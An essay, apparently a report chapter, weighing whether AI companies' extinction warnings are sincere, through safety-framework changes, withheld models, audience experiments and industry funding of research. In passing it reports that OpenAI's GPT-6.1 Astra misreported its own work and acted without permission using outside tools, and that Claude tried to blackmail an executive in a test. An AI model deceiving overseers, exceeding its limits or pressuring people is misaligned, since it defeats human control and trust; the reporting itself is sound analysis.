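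At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they test their most capable models. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top model on a popular public leaderboard, without a safety report. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available, but free users got access within days.

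On 16 April, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Outside experts called the card thin. Fuller results published later showed that the model had reached Google's early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, though not the level at which Google considers a model dangerous. Users and governments might have wanted that information in March. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google denied the accusation.

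Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and delaying the model three weeks to publish the tests with it would have slowed Google somewhat. It chose not to wait, as the downplaying claim predicts. The tests may well have been finished by March, so the case is better evidence about Google's openness than about its care. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report at all, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

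### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. All three companies have at some point made the safeguards in their frameworks depend on what competitors do.

When OpenAI announced its revised framework in April 2025, it warned that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind was looser in its 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In a footnote in 2024, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without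 equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, locking down a second model protects few people and loses its maker customers. But each company can make the same argument about the others, so the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise of a public announcement is a partial remedy, since outsiders would at least know the standard had fallen.

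*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to immature science. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warned could allow standards to fall across the industry. The study scored documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company with a vague policy could score poorly.

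Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that promises binding Anthropic alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

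This weakening of a safety promise under competition is close to what we would expect if the downplaying claim were true. Anthropic would answer that a company that stops while others continue loses its influence and makes nobody safer, and the same revision added regular public risk reports. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive.

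### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause the same week it refused to give up another commitment. The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

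The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, but the designation put much more at risk because military contractors might have had to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though a company suing for relief has reason to estimate high. Anthropic's revenue still kept growing quickly. A judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

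Anthropic also gained from its refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of that order, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of people deleting ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day. This is the clearest measured gain in customers from a stand on how AI should be used, but it is limited evidence because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses and it had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. The new users were also rewarding a stand on surveillance and weapons, and they may not react the same way to a warning about extinction.

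Amodei describes how his "race to the top" works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The only evidence for this is his own account, but the claim is plausible when a few hundred researchers can determine which company leads.

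### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to sell to the general public. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

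Sam Altman called this fear-based marketing, an accusation his critics also make against him, and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the model's false-positive rate, the share of its alarms that were wrong. The rate matters because a tool that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them imaginary, could waste more of an engineer's time than it saves. Anthropic had reported that experts who reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. But those were a small fraction of the thousands of reports, and Anthropic chose which ones to describe.

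AISLE, which sells its own AI security tools, found that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic's examples, though much of the work is finding that code among millions of lines.

Later evidence mostly supported Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no investors, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Mozilla reported that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Because Mozilla had to make the repairs itself, it had little reason to count flaws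 that weren't real.

The warning about hacking was therefore largely true, but that does not explain why Anthropic restricted the model. Anthropic charged participants five times as much as it had for its previous best model, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. A company short of chips might have limited access anyway and presented the limit as a safety measure. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a time, but it gained attention from banks and governments that it probably could not have gained through advertising.

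### The government takes the warnings seriously

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in the same week that it announced its draft prospectus. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in which OpenAI also called for a slowdown and filed confidential papers to sell shares, while both companies released their most powerful models and offered developers free tools.

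On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic did not choose this loss, so the loss is not evidence about its sincerity. It does affect how much can be inferred from the company's later warnings. Before June, an executive could call a model dangerous in public and reasonably expect to keep selling it. By September, Amodei knew that the government could immediately take his best products off the market. Warning the public had become riskier, though the warnings were still only words. He nonetheless warned more loudly, weeks before asking the public to buy shares.

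### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 11 September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the listing date had already been 2027 for months. In June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Before that, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff the company would list in 2027 or sooner.

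Stan adds that the safety explanation may still be true. A company may have several reasons to wait, and one may become more important over time. But the remark is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the company gave up nothing in September that it had not already decided to give up, and nobody outside could check which reason mattered.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next decision cost it more. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside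 tools when that might be unsafe.

Here a company gave up a finished, more capable product days or weeks before launch. Zeff calls this rare for a major developer. But the results came from OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders could not test whether the model was as bad as Jain said.

Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason not to sell such a model. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a business whose files it damaged might sue. After a summer of reports about AI agents misbehaving, another accident would have been expensive. A chief executive who thought extinction was a fantasy could have made the same choice. The sacrifice was brief, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

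None of this makes the decision less useful to the public. It shows that serving customers and preventing catastrophe sometimes require the same thing, because deception by a model annoys users now and would be alarming in a more powerful successor. The decision is harder to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are hype, since OpenAI publicly said its new model was unreliable and then did not sell it.

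### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Its aims were to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects including alignment. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on improving later ones.

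StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is paused. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a 60-day waiting period. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

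| Measure | Modelled effect | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
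| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Lifland |

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures would provide nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

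The test of a company's sincerity is how much a measure costs it, even if the measure does little for safety. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $0.8 billion, and more if customers moved to a rival in the meantime. The true figure could be much lower, because a later start might not delay the launch by as much.

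The delay also has commercial reasons. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable asset, and a company with no fear of AI would still want to protect them from theft. Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already observed of Amodei's September essay that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race, preparing to go public, and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine. The September proposal would preserve Anthropic's lead by slowing everyone, but the November decision delays only Anthropic and gives up part of that lead, so it fits Karpf's suspicion less well.

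It also went further than Anthropic's October prospectus had suggested. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, before trading began, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for over a month to protect its weights, and that safety measures might slow its growth. If this is the delay Amodei announced on 30 November, it almost certainly happened, because the company would be liable for inventing it. In that case, the jump in Anthropic's shares that day was also not a response to fresh news of the delay, since investors could have read about it eleven days earlier.

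### Which acts are costly signals

Several of these acts were expensive but are weak as costly signals, because a sceptical executive would also have had a reason for them.

| Act | What the company gave up | Why a sceptic might have done the same | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stages GPT-2 | Almost nothing | Publicity | Students rebuilt the model |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract, and possibly billions in sales | Popularity with users and staff | Court records |
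| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | General sales of its best model | Scarce chips; attention from banks and governments | A government institute tested the model |
| OpenAI delays its listing | Nothing new | Hope of a higher price | Nothing |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Weeks of sales of a better model | The product was unreliable | Very little |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Part of its lead | Protecting trade secrets | A statement in the prospectus |
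| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety-related work | Faster progress on capabilities | Better-behaved products | Nothing yet |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest costly signal. Anthropic knew of the threat in advance, stood to lose far more than the contract, and could not easily have predicted the popularity that followed. But the refusal is evidence of a belief about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company could hold that belief while dismissing the risk of extinction from AI as absurd.

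Anthropic's delay in pretraining and its transfer of staff, taken together, are the best evidence that a company believes its warnings of existential risk. Protecting trade secrets explains a few weeks of security work, but not why a company in a close race would take more than 100 people off the work that keeps it ahead. This is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe at least part of what they say, and it would be stronger if outsiders knew how many people stayed on that work. OpenAI's shelving of Astra is weaker evidence of concern about extinction and better evidence that the company's safety tests can stop a launch. Google offers no comparable sacrifice in these years, and its best-known case suggests the opposite.

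### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are well known because a company announced them or a journalist found out. Companies have more reason to announce that they held back a model than to admit that they skipped a test, so anyone who counts only the well-known cases will probably conclude that companies are more careful than they are.

Some restraint has also gone nearly unnoticed. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT, and its managers worried that releasing it would damage the company's reputation. After ChatGPT's success, Google told staff it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, and it soon rushed out Bard. Both companies were cautious when no competitor was ahead of them, but Google, at least, became less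 cautious once ChatGPT took the lead.

Some companies may also have slowed down so much that they stopped competing at the frontier. Nobody would now study them as frontier companies, so competition would already have removed the most cautious companies from the group being studied. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

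Outsiders lack a full list of launches, including those that went ahead over the objections of safety staff. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. By November, some evaluators had started work. They could begin such a list if they are free to publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks and found that no company had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

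## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

Researchers can test the hype and distraction claims directly on audiences, by giving different people different messages and comparing their reactions.

Experiments on warnings need to assign messages to people at random, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* illustrates why. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50 to 70 percent. The talk may well have caused the rise, but everyone heard it, so there was no comparison group. If half the audience had been randomly assigned to a talk on another subject, the two halves would have differed only by chance beforehand, and any large gap between their estimates afterwards would have measured the talk's effect. Such an experiment can measure how a warning affects an audience, but it can't determine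 a company's motive for giving it.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

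Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about the harms AI causes now, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three subjects.

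Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, but Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this wording mixed up two questions. In the second, participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The third included all three questions. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing so many will produce some statistically significant results by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

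| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
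| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, fits the distraction claim. It did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The published p-values suggest that any fall in the third experiment, in either the perceived likelihood or the perceived impact of immediate harm, is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points out of ten. In all four groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

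This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the next few minutes. It is weaker evidence about the effects of repeated exposure. A rating scale also lets people give both dangers a high score, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

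### Attention in ministries and laboratories

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. Many critics are concerned about these effects. Kayser-Bril, for example, thinks talk of future risks made discrimination and deepfakes seem minor to the politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act, and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control the technology.

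Hoes and Gilardi's results count against only one way that warnings of existential risk could draw attention from present harms, in which voters lose interest in those harms and lawmakers feel less pressure to act on them. Government attention could also shift without voters changing their minds. If a ministry has five AI specialists and assigns three of them to loss of control, it has two left to work on hiring software, however worried the public remains about it.

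The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the other routes exist. Researchers could test one of them by sending a briefing on the risk of extinction from AI to randomly chosen legislative offices, sending the rest a briefing on another subject, and recording which AI bills each group later supported.

### Messages that move people to act

Warnings about extinction do badly when people have to choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The aim was to find out what would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Participants answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages.

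Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The acknowledgements name no funder. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four take extinction seriously and say that early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that message fail. However, they do have a strategy to promote, which is to use worries about jobs and children to win audits and safety tests that would also help prevent a catastrophe. This reverses the distraction claim, since it treats present harms as a way to get rules on future ones.

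The scores are relative, so a theme can rank last and still persuade people. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, both fearful and hopeful messages about existential risk raised support for regulating AI.

A company that wanted the public to demand strict rules, as the capture claim might suggest, would do better to talk about jobs than about extinction. Warnings of extinction would suit a company that wanted to sound powerful without provoking a political backlash. But Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have also spoken publicly about AI's effect on jobs, which executives trying to avoid a backlash would have had good reason not to do. Trippenbach and colleagues think such statements made the subject more prominent.

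### Experts given something to read

Warnings may affect experts differently, since they have usually heard the arguments before. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme whose fellows include AI safety researchers, funded the work. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then read a passage and rated the statements again.

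Each participant got one of four passages at random:

- an explanation of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of several new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to start an investment fund
- a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

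Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. The passages did not differ significantly in their effects. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only large differences.

Field also found that the experts who knew least about safety research tended to be the least concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. However, the link was weak, and scepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity if people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. Field's experiment gives the unfamiliarity explanation little support, since reading some of the arguments hardly changed anyone's mind.

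If one passage barely changes experts' views, a few company statements are unlikely to explain why so many experts worry about extinction. Years of such statements might have more effect.

### Does danger sell?

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether a warning of extinction makes people more willing to buy a company's products or invest in it. This is a serious gap in the evidence on the hype claim. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how powerful they thought AI was, but their article does not report the answers. They have published the data, so other researchers could analyze the answers.

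*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign of this among 718 American readers. Another 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three sources: a Center for AI Safety paper that compares AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons; a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google; and a frontier company's warning about its own product, Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

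These readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the average rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points in the four other groups. These readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

Several questions came closer to measuring how capable readers thought AI was and whether they would want to use it.

| Share of "Doomsday" readers with a definite opinion who | Change after reading |
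|---|---|
| expected AI to match or beat doctors within 10–20 years | −4 points |
| expected AI to match or beat teachers within 10–20 years | +4 points |
| expected AI to replace human experts | +9 points |
| would prefer AI to manage their medical treatment | −6 points |
| would prefer AI to teach children | −4 points |

The group was so small that chance could explain any of these changes. The rise in the share expecting AI to replace experts comes closest to suggesting that danger makes AI look powerful. Even if that effect is real, the readers did not become more interested in using AI.

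An older experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public money, or banning it. Some first read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and others read that it could solve many of the world's problems. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the promise and 2.50 with neither. Of these differences, only the one between the warning and the promise was statistically significant. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with pictures of the Terminator and other menacing film robots. The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the study.

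Both experiments are some evidence against the hype claim, because warnings made people like AI less or left their opinion unchanged. But the participants were members of the public who weren't making a purchasing decision. A manager choosing software might dislike what AI is doing to society and still conclude from a warning that their company needs it.

A proper test would show managers or investors the same description of a model, with or without a warning from its maker, and ask what they would pay. If their answers typically differed from the average by half its value, reliably detecting a 4 percent rise in price would take about 2,500 people in each group. Detecting a 1.5 percent rise, the break-even point for the invented company whose chief executive warned of extinction, would take more than 17,000. An effect large enough to make warnings profitable could therefore be too small for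 an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

### When listeners know about the conflict

People who hear a chief executive warn about AI usually know that the speaker owns part of an AI company, and they might be expected to allow for that interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well listeners allow for such conflicts in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about this conflict of interest, and others were not.

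Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about the conflict and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who did not know. Cain and his colleagues proposed that some advisers inflate their figures because they expect a discount, and that others feel free to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

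The three researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 with estimates of house prices. Other results have been more favourable to disclosure. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped in their experiment. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that the prospect of disclosing a conflict of interest led many advisers to turn it down when they could, and their advice improved. The founder of an AI company can't easily turn down the conflict, because it is part of the job.

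Guessers in the jar experiment at least knew that their advisers wanted a high number. People who hear Amodei warn about extinction may know that he owns shares in Anthropic without knowing whether this leads him to overstate or understate the risk. A listener who adjusts for the shares in the wrong direction will end up further from the truth than one who ignores them.

None of the AI experiments compared the same warning from a company head and from someone with no stake, so they cannot show how much listeners discount a warning because it comes from a company head. Many people already distrust AI developers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent thought they did.

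## Industry and donor money in AI risk research

People who distrust AI developers can turn to university researchers and nonprofit evaluators, but their opinions are less independent than they look if they are funded by the developers or by donors who own shares in them. The expert surveys compared industry with academia by employer, so their academic group could include professors who have grants from AI companies or own shares in them.

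### How researchers measure financial ties

The quickest way to measure industry involvement in AI research is to check the affiliations listed on papers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson did this for leading AI conferences and reported in Science in 2023 that the share of papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Industry also built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010.

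Authors' affiliations don't show whether a paper was funded by a grant. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for grants in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The share of papers that credited a company with funding was 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. These figures are far below 38 percent, partly because a Google employee, for example, receives a salary and has no grant to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their count as a lower bound.

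For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla used CVs to look for past industry ties among 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the research funding of 149, of whom 77 had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 had received such funding. The number with ties rose to 32 when student fellowships and past jobs were included.

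The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because a summer internship long ago counts as much as a current grant. Direct funding went to 19 of the 33 ethicists, only slightly more than the about 17 expected at the rate for all professors. The missing data matter more, because the share of the whole group that received company money could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 118 professors with unknown funding had received any, to 73 percent, if all of them had.

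The most demanding method checks authors' declarations against public records. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) did this for 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. Authors declared a competing interest in only 13 percent of the papers, but public records showed that 49 percent had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie.

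The 49 percent includes papers whose authors had only co-written a paper with a company's researchers, the most common kind of tie, so it is not the share of papers whose authors took money. But public records also miss most of the money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues read the CVs of academics who had edited some of the papers and found that public records covered only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them. Some researchers may not consider their funding a conflict. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests.

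| Study | Sample | Method | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Leading AI conferences, 2020 | Affiliations | 38% of papers |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences, 2020 | Acknowledgements | 11% of papers |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding | CVs and websites | 52% funded directly |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 papers on social media | Public records | 49% of papers |

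None of these methods reliably detects shares in a private company, free computing credits or early access to a model. A researcher who needs to study an unreleased version of Claude has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if the company pays them nothing. Ahmed and his co-authors found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, so hopes of a future job must be common, but they leave no record. The four studies also don't separate research on existential risk from other work, so they show how common company money is in the surrounding fields but not how much of it pays for warnings.

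### Where the tobacco comparison holds

In 1954 American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with scientists who studied smoking and health. They set up a research council, which said by 1986 that it had spent over $130 million on independent research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good. But lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

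Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same purposes as tobacco companies' funding did. It can improve a company's image, give it influence over universities, steer researchers' questions and identify friendly academics. They don't claim that technology companies intend this, because the proof of tobacco companies' intent came from lawsuits that have no equivalent in technology. Their best evidence of steering comes from Google, where managers told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their papers, as shown in documents that Reuters obtained in 2020.

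Google has used the same argument against its critics. It dismissed work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because the group received funding from Oracle, a software company with an interest in hurting Google.

The comparison with tobacco firms fails most obviously because those firms paid to create doubt about a harm that independent scientists had found, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI warn of a possible harm themselves, and many independent scientists agree with them. An investor or company that asks for more proof before any regulation is more like a tobacco firm. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that technology has brought large benefits, that its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer, and that critics often need the companies' permission to study their systems.

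One part of the tobacco industry's research programme resembles what critics accuse AI companies of doing. When the industry's council couldn't blame lung cancer on something else, it funded basic cancer research that was useful but unrelated to cigarettes. An AI company could likewise fund sound research on human extinction to occupy scientists who might otherwise study bias or surveillance.

Comparing the subjects that funded and unfunded researchers choose can reveal possible industry influence on what gets studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They can't show that the money caused the difference, since companies may support people who already prefer certain topics.

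Technology companies have also funded research on the present harms of AI. Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in funding a $20 million programme on fairness, and Google sponsored each of the first three conferences of FAccT, the main academic meeting on fairness and accountability in computing. The companies probably would not have funded this work if they only wanted to suppress the subject. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that the funding influences the field more subtly, by favouring researchers who treat fairness as a mathematical problem that engineers can solve.

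Company support for AI risk research has limits. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper, which Emily Bender co-wrote, discussed bias and environmental harm, not extinction. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations.

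### A policy article with undisclosed ties

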